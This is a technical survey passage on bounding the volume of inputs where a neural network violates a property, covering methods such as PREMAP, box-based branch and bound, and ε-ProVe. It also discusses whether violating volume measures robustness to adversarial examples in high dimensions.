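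A program can save work by splitting only where necessary. If bounds on the output prove that a star is entirely safe or entirely in violation of the property, the program can add the star's volume to the corresponding total without splitting the remaining units. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies this principle, called branch and bound, to the signs of units. It reports better results than earlier methods on problems with medium- to high-dimensional inputs.

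Approximate stars alone can't provide the violating volume. At an unstable unit, they add a coefficient for the unit's output and allow it a range of values instead of splitting. In the VGG16 test with 3,000 varying pixels, the final star had 4,871 coefficients, so its constraints no longer described a polytope of inputs. In the two-unit example, each unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, and the approximation allows any output from max(0, z) to (z + 1)/2. Adding the two upper limits gives x₁ + 1/2, which is at least 1/2 everywhere in the square. The approximation therefore cannot rule out a violation at any input, although most of the square is safe.

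## Bounding the violating volume by approximating preimages, 2020 to 2026

A program that cannot list every linear region can still bound the violating volume. The total volume of disjoint polytopes inside the violating region is a lower bound, and the total volume of polytopes that cover the region is an upper bound. Researchers call these two sets of polytopes inner and outer approximations of the preimage of the violating outputs. Approximating the preimage of the acceptable outputs also works, but then the inner approximation gives the upper bound on the violating volume and the outer approximation gives the lower bound. For example, if disjoint polytopes of acceptable inputs fill 90% of the input box, at most 10% of the box violates the property.

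In 2020, Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret computed exact preimages for the networks of VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses the vertical motion of two aircraft. These networks have only one hidden layer of 21 units, but when Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method on nine of them, it took an average of 6,363 seconds per network and produced 131 polytopes.

INVPROP, which Suhas Kotha, Christopher Brix and colleagues published in 2023, computes outer approximations instead. To bound the input of a hidden unit, it considers only network inputs whose output could lie in the target set. This gives narrower ranges, which exclude more inputs, and the method repeats the process. According to Zhang and colleagues, refining every layer this way takes time quadratic in the network's depth.

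### One bound and one split by hand

A unit is undecided over a box if its input z can be either negative or positive there. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z, with l < 0 < u. Then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the origin.

For the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, both units have l = −1 and u = 1. Adding the two lower bounds gives

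f(x) ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + α₂(x₁ − x₂).

Any input where the right-hand side is at least 1/2 must be a violation. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, these inputs form the corner x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2, which has area 1/8. With both slopes equal to 1, they form the strip x₁ ≥ 3/4, which has area 1/4, the most that any choice of slopes can achieve. The two upper bounds are the same as in the approximate star and rule out no input. The violating share therefore lies between 25% and 100%.

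Splitting on the first unit tightens both bounds. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, this unit outputs exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. The lower bound still gives x₁ ≥ 3/4, and the part of the strip on this side has area 7/32. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the unit outputs 0 and the lower bound gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2, which describes the violating triangle exactly, with area 1/16. The inner approximation now has area 9/32. The upper bounds give regions of area 5/12 and 1/4, so the outer approximation has area 2/3.

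| Pieces | Lower bound on violating share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 25% | 100% |
| Two halves, cut at x₁ = 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| Two halves, cut where the first unit switches | 28.1% | 66.7% |
| All four linear regions | 31.25% | 31.25% |

Cutting the square at x₁ = 1/2 narrows the range of both units without deciding either, so it helps less here.

### The PREMAP algorithm

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, automates this procedure for networks with several layers. For an inner approximation, it works as follows:

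1. Find a range for the input of every unit over the current piece, and replace each undecided unit by its two linear bounds.
2. Start from the output and substitute these bounds layer by layer, back to the input. To bound the output from below, use a unit's lower bound where its weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative.
3. The result is one linear inequality on the input for each condition on the output. Together with the limits of the piece, these inequalities define a polytope that lies inside the preimage.
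4. Adjust the slopes α to enlarge the polytope.
5. Choose the piece where the gap between the volumes of the preimage and the polytope is largest.
6. Split it on an input or on a unit, and repeat the earlier steps for both halves.

An outer approximation uses upper bounds on the output instead of lower bounds, with slopes adjusted to shrink the polytope. Stopping at any time still leaves a valid approximation.

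In the two-unit example, the half where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 has no gap after the first split, so the fifth step picks the other half. Splitting that half on the second unit makes the inner approximation exact, with three polytopes instead of four.

The fourth step needs a measure of volume that responds to small changes in the slopes. The obvious measure is the fraction of N random points in the piece that fall inside the polytope. However, this fraction stays constant until a point crosses the boundary, so it gives no direction for improvement. PREMAP replaces the yes-or-no test for each point with the smooth function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), where y is the smallest of the polytope's linear bounds at that point. A point that misses the polytope narrowly, with y = −0.1, scores 0.475, while one with y = −2 scores 0.12. For several conditions, a smooth formula also replaces the minimum:

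volume ≈ (vol(piece)/N) · Σ σ(−log(e^(−g₁(xⱼ)) + … + e^(−g_K(xⱼ)))), summed over the points x₁, …, x_N,

where g₁, …, g_K are the linear bounds. Gradient methods can then adjust the slopes. A poor choice of slopes gives a smaller polytope, but never an invalid one, since the bounds hold for every α between 0 and 1.

PREMAP also uses the smooth score to choose which input to split. It tries halving the range of each input and keeps the split with the best total score. The smooth score is useful early in a run, when every polytope may still be empty and the plain count would be zero whichever input is split. Compared with choosing splits by the plain count, it reduced the computation time for inner approximations by about half on average across the control tasks below.

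When PREMAP splits on a unit, it chooses the one whose sign divides the sample points most evenly. Beyond the first layer, the boundary where a unit switches is generally bent, so the two sides are not polytopes, and PREMAP describes them with linear bounds on the unit's input. An inner approximation can therefore leave an uncovered strip between its two polytopes.

### Results on control and image tasks

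Zhang and colleagues measure quality by coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by that of the preimage. Coverage is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one. The inner and outer targets were 0.9 and 1.1 for VCAS, and 0.75 and 1.25 for three controllers. Their tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft on the Moon, and steering an aircraft into formation behind a leader. In each case, the preimage is the set of inputs for which the network chooses a particular action. All these runs split on inputs.

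| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Inner: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) | Outer: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (average) | 4 | 21 | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 | 1 | 1.041 | 1.0 |
| Pole on cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 | 22 | 1.246 | 11.5 |
| Moon lander | 8 | 128 | 97 | 0.751 | 76.2 | 90 | 1.249 | 72.3 |
| Aircraft formation | 8 | 512 | 677 | 0.750 | 589.9 | 43 | 1.244 | 41.5 |

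PREMAP was about 600 times faster than the exact method on VCAS, but it missed about 9% of the preimage. It was also faster than a newer version of INVPROP on the controllers. For the pole on a cart, INVPROP took 225 seconds to reach an outer coverage of 1.119, while PREMAP took 5.8 seconds to reach 1.242. These times are not directly comparable because INVPROP's result is tighter. On the other two controllers, PREMAP was faster and its outer approximations were tighter.

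For handwritten digits, PREMAP splits on units. The classifier has 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 units, and the task is to approximate the set of altered images that it still classifies correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, two polytopes covered essentially the whole preimage in about 3 seconds. With changes of up to 0.09, PREMAP needed 563 polytopes and 366 seconds to reach a coverage of 0.751. Raising the limit from just 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box of allowed images by about 10⁵², because each of its 784 sides becomes a sixth longer.

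Varying fewer pixels does not always make the problem easier, because larger changes to those pixels leave more units undecided. When the 16 pixels in a central 4 × 4 patch could take any values, coverage reached only 0.427 after 514 seconds.

High coverage of the acceptable inputs can still give a loose bound on the violating volume. Suppose 99.9% of a box is acceptable. An inner approximation with coverage 0.9 shows only that violations fill at most about 10% of the box, a hundred times the true share. The whole box, used as an outer approximation, already has coverage 1.001, so the algorithm stops at once with a lower bound of zero on violations. Measuring a small violating share requires approximating the preimage of the violating outputs directly.

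### The 2025 successor

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which concentrates on splitting units. Its most useful change is to favour units whose linear bounds are loosest, because an even division of the sample points does not show how much a split will tighten the bounds. PREMAP2 also finalizes some pieces without the computationally intensive bound calculations and passes the consequences of a split back to earlier layers.

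In one test, the pixels in a square patch of a colour photograph of a traffic sign could take any colour. The patch measured 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so 27 to 108 inputs varied. For a network with 900 hidden units, PREMAP2 reached an inner coverage of 0.9 within ten minutes in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for PREMAP. For a convolutional network with 28,800 units in its first layer alone, PREMAP2 did so in 70% of cases and PREMAP in 36%.

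The reported gains on the controllers overstate PREMAP2's practical advantage over PREMAP. Björklund and colleagues made both programs split on units, which suits PREMAP badly in low dimension because splitting one input can decide many units at once. For the pole on a cart, PREMAP2 reached a coverage of 0.776 in 21 seconds, while PREMAP reached only 0.266 in ten minutes. With splits on inputs, PREMAP had needed only 31 seconds. For the aircraft formation task, PREMAP2 stopped at 0.465 after ten minutes, whereas PREMAP had reached 0.75 in about three minutes on a region of the same size by splitting inputs.

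### Sampled volumes

Apart from rounding errors, PREMAP's inner polytopes are certain to lie inside the preimage, but the program only estimates their volumes, by drawing random points and counting how many land in each polytope. Zhang and colleagues call their guarantees exact, arguing that sampling only guides the search. This argument supports the claim that the polytopes lie inside the preimage, but not claims about their volume.

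The gap appears in their test of whether at least a proportion p of the box has acceptable outputs. The program returns "true" when the estimated volume of the inner approximation reaches p, but the soundness proof assumes that the exact volume has reached it. For p = 90%, the program returned "true" for the VCAS network at 90.8% and for the pole and Moon controllers at 90.0%. With 10,000 random points, a share near 90% has a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 90.0% doesn't establish that the exact volume reaches 90%. Stopping as soon as an estimate reaches the target also favours estimates that are too high. For a digit classifier on which a leading verifier returned no result within its time limit, PREMAP covered 100% of the box "up to sampling error", so there could still be a small set of misclassified images.

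Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that their volumes are inexact and add confidence intervals. They use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing points with repetition allowed and recomputes the volumes. With 2,000 points per piece, most of their 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. When a piece has too few points left, they draw new ones with hit-and-run. If all 2,000 points land in the polytope, however, every bootstrap sample gives 100% and the interval has zero width, even though about 0.1% of the piece could easily lie outside.

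Their fairness experiment shows how large the sampling error can be. A network with two hidden units predicts whether a person has a high income, and the inputs follow a realistic, non-uniform distribution. PREMAP2 split both units, so its polytopes matched the preimage exactly. Its estimates of the probability of a "high income" prediction for women averaged 0.584, with a spread of 0.026 between runs. The method of Boetius and colleagues, which needs no sampling, put this probability between 0.564 and 0.574. PREMAP2 accounts for the distribution by weighting uniformly random points, and here a few points have most of the total weight.

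For a larger network, Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap between men and women always exceeds their threshold of 0.15. Their average bounds are at least 0.669 for men and at most 0.532 for women, which guarantees a gap of only 0.137 and so does not support that conclusion.

Computing exact volumes is feasible for networks with few inputs. After splits on inputs, each polytope for the Moon lander has eight dimensions and at most 19 inequalities, 16 from its box and three from the output conditions. At the speed of Lawrence's formula in Enge's ten-dimensional test, computing the volumes of the 120 polytopes used to reach the Moon lander's verdict would take about 18 seconds. PREMAP took 429 seconds to find those polytopes. Calculating with fractions would then remove the sampling error.

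Coverage also depends on sampling, because its denominator is the volume of the true preimage, which PREMAP estimates by running the network on random points from the box. Anyone who wants only an estimate of the violating share can therefore stop after this sampling step. The polytopes show where the violations are, and they give guaranteed bounds if their volumes are computed exactly.

### Certain bounds from boxes

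Boetius and colleagues avoid computing the volumes of general polytopes by applying branch and bound to boxes, whose volumes are trivial to compute. In each round, their algorithm selects the most probable undecided boxes and computes linear bounds on the network's output over each. It adds the probability of boxes that entirely violate the property to the lower bound on the violation rate, subtracts the probability of entirely safe boxes from the upper bound, and splits each remaining box in two.

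In the two-unit example, suppose the algorithm cuts the square into four vertical strips of width 1/4. On the rightmost strip, the linear lower bound 2x₁ − 1 is at least 1/2, so the whole strip violates the property. On the leftmost strip, the upper bound on f is at most 0.3, so the strip is safe. The two middle strips are undecided, so the violating share lies between 25% and 75%. PREMAP would also count the part of an undecided strip where a linear inequality proves a violation. This method counts a box only once it is proved entirely safe or entirely violating, so it needs many small boxes along a slanted boundary.

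The bounds for the three ACAS Xu networks and property φ₂ tighten as follows, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Result | Network 4-3 | Network 4-9 | Network 5-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |

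After a minute, the bounds were just tight enough to show that network 5-8 violates φ₂ on at least 1.55% of the box and network 4-9 on less than 1.55%. The algorithm had not yet found any box of violations for 4-9.

Boetius and colleagues prove that their bounds are always valid. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the threshold and the rule for choosing cuts eventually cuts every input. Their fastest rule, which estimates the benefit of each cut, may not cut every input, but alternating it with cuts along the longest side ensures this with little loss of speed. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the program does not account for rounding errors.

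Boxes also make non-uniform inputs easy to handle, because the probability of a box has a simple formula for independent inputs and for many other common distributions. One can express correlated Gaussian inputs as linear combinations of independent ones and add that linear step to the front of the network.

Splitting the input space into boxes works poorly when there are many inputs. On a benchmark built from US census data, the algorithm took less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but more than an hour for eight. On the traffic-sign patches, it reached the inner coverage target in 29% of cases for the fully connected network and 13% for the convolutional one. Most of these cases needed no splitting. Splitting on units would help with many inputs, as it does in PREMAP2, but the resulting pieces are not boxes, and Boetius and colleagues note that integrating over them takes a lot of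 computation.

### Accepting boxes on statistical evidence

The 2024 method ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, gives up certainty to gain speed. It draws n random points from a box and runs the network on them. The network's output is set up so that a negative value means a violation. If no output is negative, the method accepts the box as safe. If all are negative, it counts the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box, unless the sides have reached a minimum length ε. If 1,000 sampled points are all safe, the rule for plain sampling gives 99.3% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe.

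Boetius and colleagues report that, on the three ACAS Xu networks, ε-ProVe gave upper bounds on the violation rate of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%, with 99.9% confidence, in 20 to 65 seconds. Their own algorithm found tighter bounds for the first and third networks within 10 seconds, and those bounds are certain. It produced a tighter bound in less time than ε-ProVe in 13 of 36 cases.

If only the rate matters, plain sampling would do even better. For the network with a true rate of 1.43%, 10,000 random points from the whole box would typically give an upper bound of about 1.8% at the same confidence, and running such a small network 10,000 times takes very little time. Unlike plain sampling, ε-ProVe also maps the safe and unsafe areas, and its inventors suggest using this map to retrain the network where it fails.

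Such a map can contain thousands of boxes. Marzari and colleagues released RF-ProVe in November 2025 to find fewer, larger ones. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains many shallow decision trees on random subsets of them. A decision tree repeatedly cuts the input space at a value of one input, so each of its final pieces is a box. The method keeps the boxes in which every labelled point has the desired output. It then tests each box with 1,379 new points and discards the box if any of them fail. If they all pass, at least 99.5% of the box has the desired output, with 99.9% confidence.

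The next table gives their comparison for inner approximations. "Error" is the share of the returned volume that does not belong to the preimage.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Moon lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 |
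| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target for aircraft formation. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. Without the fresh test points, the error rose to about 3.5% on both the Moon lander and the formation task.

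These measured errors are better evidence than the theorem meant to support them. The theorem's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, and a forest can produce a thousand boxes. For the confidence to hold for 1,024 boxes at once, each box would need 2,761 fresh points, about twice the current 1,379. A box that already contains 1,379 labelled points skips the fresh test, even though the tree selected that box because all of those points had the desired output.

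The proof also adds up the volumes of boxes that may overlap. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from −0.005 to 0.995 overlap almost entirely. If only the last 0.005 of the first and the first 0.005 of the second are bad, each interval is 99.5% good, but their union has an error of almost 1%. With many boxes around a shared core, the error could grow much larger, as in the sunflower construction.

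The coverage guarantee requires too many labelled points to be practical. With eight inputs and the tree depth used in the experiments, the theorem requires over 10¹⁵, while RF-ProVe uses 20,000. The coverage figures therefore come from counting random test points, as PREMAP's do.

An error of 0.3% may be acceptable for mapping where a controller takes a certain action, but it is too large for certifying rare failures. With that error, the ACAS Xu network that violates φ₂ on 0.15% of its box would be indistinguishable from a safe one.

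## Whether uniform violating volume measures robustness in high dimensions

Violating volume measures the share of permitted inputs that cause a failure, but an attacker needs only one such input and can search for it. In a network with a handful of input dimensions, a small share usually also means that failures are hard to find. With hundreds of dimensions, an attacker can succeed easily even when the share is too small for any experiment to detect.

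### A linear classifier with d inputs

Suppose a classifier adds up d inputs, each of which may shift by up to ε in either direction. The sum can then rise by at most dε. If the decision boundary is dε/2 above the original sum, an attacker can reach it in any dimension by raising every input by ε/2.

Random shifts mostly cancel. Write them as εu₁, …, εu_d, where each uᵢ is uniform between −1 and 1, and let S be the sum of the u's. The violating share of the box is the probability that S ≥ d/2. For any t > 0, the quantity e^(t(S − d/2)) is at least 1 when S ≥ d/2 and positive otherwise, so its mean is at least the violating share. The mean of e^(tu) for a single input is (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(2t), and comparing power series term by term shows that this is at most e^(t²/6). The inputs are independent, so the means multiply:

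violating share ≤ e^(−td/2) · e^(t²d/6).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 3/2, which gives

violating share ≤ e^(−3d/8).

For five inputs, the bound is 0.153, and the exact share, from the formula for a cube cut by one inequality, is 0.025. For 784 inputs, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁸, although the attack is just as easy.

The same violating share can therefore correspond to very different levels of robustness. If 1% of the box violates the property, this classifier's boundary lies at 59% of the largest possible rise with five inputs, but at only 4.8% with 784 inputs, where an attacker needs less than a twentieth of the permitted shift.

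### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared such changes with random ones. In d dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along the shortest path to the boundary, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest attack to reach the boundary. If the attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m). For example, it is only about 10 when m is 1% of d.

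In the linear example with 784 inputs, the shortest attack has length 14ε. A random direction typically meets the boundary only after about 392ε, well outside the box, whose corners are 28ε from its centre. A typical random point in the box is 16ε from the centre, which is further than the length of the attack, but it is not close to the boundary.

The proof also covers curved boundaries if they are nearly flat near the input. Fawzi and co-authors tested the prediction on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. They searched random subspaces with as many dimensions as the input space, down to a hundredth as many. The average distances to the boundary were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Their table does not include single random directions, for which the theory allows much more variation.

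Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to predict attacks from random errors. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and suppose that a fraction μ of the noisy copies cause an error. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is at distance

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23 in every dimension. The noise itself typically has length 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072, the number of inputs for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

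Ford and co-authors checked this on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error by following the gradient of the loss. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The CIFAR-10 model that deviated most had been trained on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, and its errors were further away than predicted. A similarly trained classifier for handwritten digits did not fit the pattern, because it resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise.

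A violating share can thus be informative about attacks if it is measured at a suitable scale. In the linear example, making the box about ten times as wide raises the share to 1%. A few thousand random points are enough to estimate that share, and a formula like Ford's then gives the distance to the boundary. The extrapolation fails if the boundary bends between the two scales.

### Concentration of measure

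On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point is close to any set that covers a substantial part of the surface. This is an example of concentration of measure. A given hemisphere and the points within 0.2 of it make up 60% of a unit sphere's surface in three dimensions and more than 99.99% in 500 dimensions.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this effect on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart. It made no errors on 20 million new random points. But a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with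 fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

They also proved that, for any classifier on this task that misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits this distance to about 0.10, and a rate of one in ten million still limits it to about 0.23. Keeping errors 0.5 away on average would require an error rate below 10⁻²⁸. Volume and distance are therefore linked on this task, but only through volumes too small to measure by plain sampling.

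The limit does not apply to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and co-authors constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but is at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained an ordinary network, which had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of only 1.3. A network could therefore be much harder to attack without making fewer errors on ordinary images.

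Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images in the unit cube. Suppose that the density of a class is nowhere more than U times the uniform density and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class. Then a random image from the class is misclassified, or lies within Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

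1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread uniformly over the cube, then U is 1 and, for ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97% in every dimension. A change of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each by only 0.036.

Real images are far more concentrated. If a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for ε below about 9.3. The guarantee is also weak when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the linear example.

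Shafahi and co-authors separated the effect of dimension from that of the data by replacing each pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the attack needed to defeat every possible classifier becomes exactly b times as long, but so does the image, so the higher resolution makes no fundamental difference. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 inputs. The photographs were much easier to attack, and they attribute this to the photographs' greater variety.

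These experiments date from 2016 to 2019 and used classifiers that are now old and small. Later work has mostly tested or extended the explanation. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that requiring attacked images to remain realistic removed 90% of adversarial errors on a controlled visual task. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric argument to image networks with random weights. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes the effect in terms of mean squared error, which tends to zero as a change of fixed length is spread over more inputs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, concentration alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

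### The case for measuring volume

Many failures involve no attacker who picks the most harmful error. When errors come from a worn sensor or electrical noise, it is reasonable to ask how often they cause a failure. Many controllers also have few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with five and the rocket lander with nine, and in so few dimensions a small violating share still gives some information about how far away failures are. The share can also rank networks that all fail the yes-or-no check, as it did for ACAS Xu property φ₂.

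Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, defined robustness as the probability of a violation under a chosen distribution of inputs. To estimate very small probabilities, they used multi-level splitting, which resembles the chain of bodies in volume algorithms. Each input gets a score that is zero or more if it violates the property. The method does the following:

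1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and set a threshold that the best-scoring 10% reach.
2. Copy those inputs until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by a random walk that stays above the threshold.
3. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches zero, and multiply the fractions that passed.

One experiment used 500 properties of a six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the properties fail. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about 3 minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest failures.

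Splitting has to stop at some probability, or it would run forever when there are no violations. In one experiment, Webb and co-authors stopped at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With that limit, the method would return zero for the linear classifier with 784 inputs. They acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

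Accepting a small risk also makes guarantees easier to obtain. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies robustness to random perturbations with a stated probability. At a probability of 99.99%, its certified limits were up to 78.9% larger than worst-case limits for small networks, and up to 32.8% larger for large ones.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) built such a tolerance into training. An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause an error. The method trains on the worst part of a random sample of perturbations. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value.

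| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images correct under at least 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic, ρ > 0 | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Probabilistic training avoids the ten-point loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes, and it gives the best results under random perturbations. But an attacker can make the trained network misclassify almost every image.

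Their theory explains both results. For two classes with Gaussian distributions and perturbations drawn from a ball, they proved that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fraction ρ of perturbations shrinks like 1/√d, while the loss from requiring full adversarial robustness does not shrink. But the weaker requirement also becomes easier to meet as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier needs a margin of only about 4% of the ball's radius to classify 99% of the perturbed inputs correctly.

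Newer experiments suggest that probabilistic robustness may not need its own training methods. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, and in most cases it improved both more than the methods designed for random perturbations did, although those methods kept higher accuracy on unchanged images. This result seems to conflict with Robey's table, but the choice of measure could explain part of the difference. Among images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation, 97.6% pass the 99% test after adversarial training and 94.4% after probabilistic training.

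Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect the two approaches through a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound simplifies to a limit on the probability of an error under noise, which is at most the average loss under noise divided by the smallest loss an error can have. An error gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so with the usual cross-entropy loss the divisor is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.069 would therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 10%.

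Improving this bound means reducing the average loss on noisy inputs, as in ordinary noise training. The new method has the same aim but samples adversarial examples, and it gives less weight to those with the highest loss to correct for having selected them. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. Since plain noise training gained almost nothing in Robey's experiment, the improvement probably comes from sampling harder inputs.

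### What uniform volume leaves out

Even without an attacker, uniform noise can be a poor model of faults, because it perturbs each input independently. Suppose a change in lighting shifts all inputs of the linear classifier by the same amount, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. A quarter of these shifts reach the boundary, whether there are five inputs or 784, yet the uniform violating share for 784 inputs is below 10⁻¹²⁷.

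Real inputs also occupy a tiny part of the box. A uniformly random image looks like static, so a violation rate over all possible images mostly measures the network's behavior on static. Two networks could agree on every photograph and still have very different violation rates. Restricting the box to small changes around one real image helps, but most points in the smaller box are still that image with independent noise on every pixel.

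The violating share also depends on how one encodes the inputs. If we replace each of the linear classifier's five inputs with four copies, each with a quarter of the weight, the same attack works. But noise now cancels among 20 inputs, and the exact violating share drops from 2.5% to 0.003%. Shafahi's enlarged digits are similar, because the higher resolution adds inputs but no information.

A change of variable can reverse the ranking of two controllers by violating volume. For example, suppose the only input to each controller is the distance r to another aircraft, between 100 and 10,000 metres. Controller A fails below 1,000 metres and controller B fails above 8,000 metres. An engineer could supply either r or its logarithm, y = log r, and adjust the network so that every decision stays the same. But a uniform distribution of y gives r a density proportional to 1/r, which gives more weight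 to short distances.

| Controller | Violating share, uniform in r | Violating share, uniform in log r |
|---|---|---|
| A, fails below 1,000 m | 9.1% | 50% |
| B, fails above 8,000 m | 20.2% | 4.8% |

A is the better controller by the first measure and B by the second. This disagreement arises from non-linear changes of scale, and physical quantities often have several reasonable scales. Changing units from metres to feet would make no difference, because it stretches the box and the violating region equally. The problem also affects networks with few inputs, so low dimension alone does not make the uniform share meaningful.

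### Using a realistic input distribution

The natural reply is to replace volume with the probability of a violation under the inputs the system will actually receive. This probability is the same whether an input is encoded as r or log r, because the distribution of r determines the distribution of log r. It also weights correlated faults and unrealistic images by how likely they are to occur.

The main difficulty is finding the input distribution. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, base their criterion on pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the real distribution. With probability at least 1 − ε, the outputs for such a pair must differ by at most k times as much as the inputs. They expect the exact distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard one instead. That brings back the arbitrary choice, since a Gaussian in r is not a Gaussian in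 log r. The Gaussian inputs in ProbStar's tests are one such choice.

When there are few inputs, partial knowledge of their real distribution can be enough to give a useful bound on the failure probability. If the real density is never more than M times the uniform density, the real failure probability is at most M times the violating share. Suppose each of five inputs is independently uniform over an unknown half of its range. Then M is 2⁵ = 32, so with a violating share of 0.15% the failure probability is at most 4.8%. With 784 such inputs, M is about 10²³⁶, so even with a violating share of 10⁻¹²⁷ the bound is far above 1.

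Recorded inputs can replace a formula for the input distribution, but they have the same limits as uniform sampling. A small additive error is easy to reach, but estimating rare failures takes a huge number of recordings or an assumed model. A controller's decisions also affect which inputs it receives next, so repairing the controller can change the distribution.

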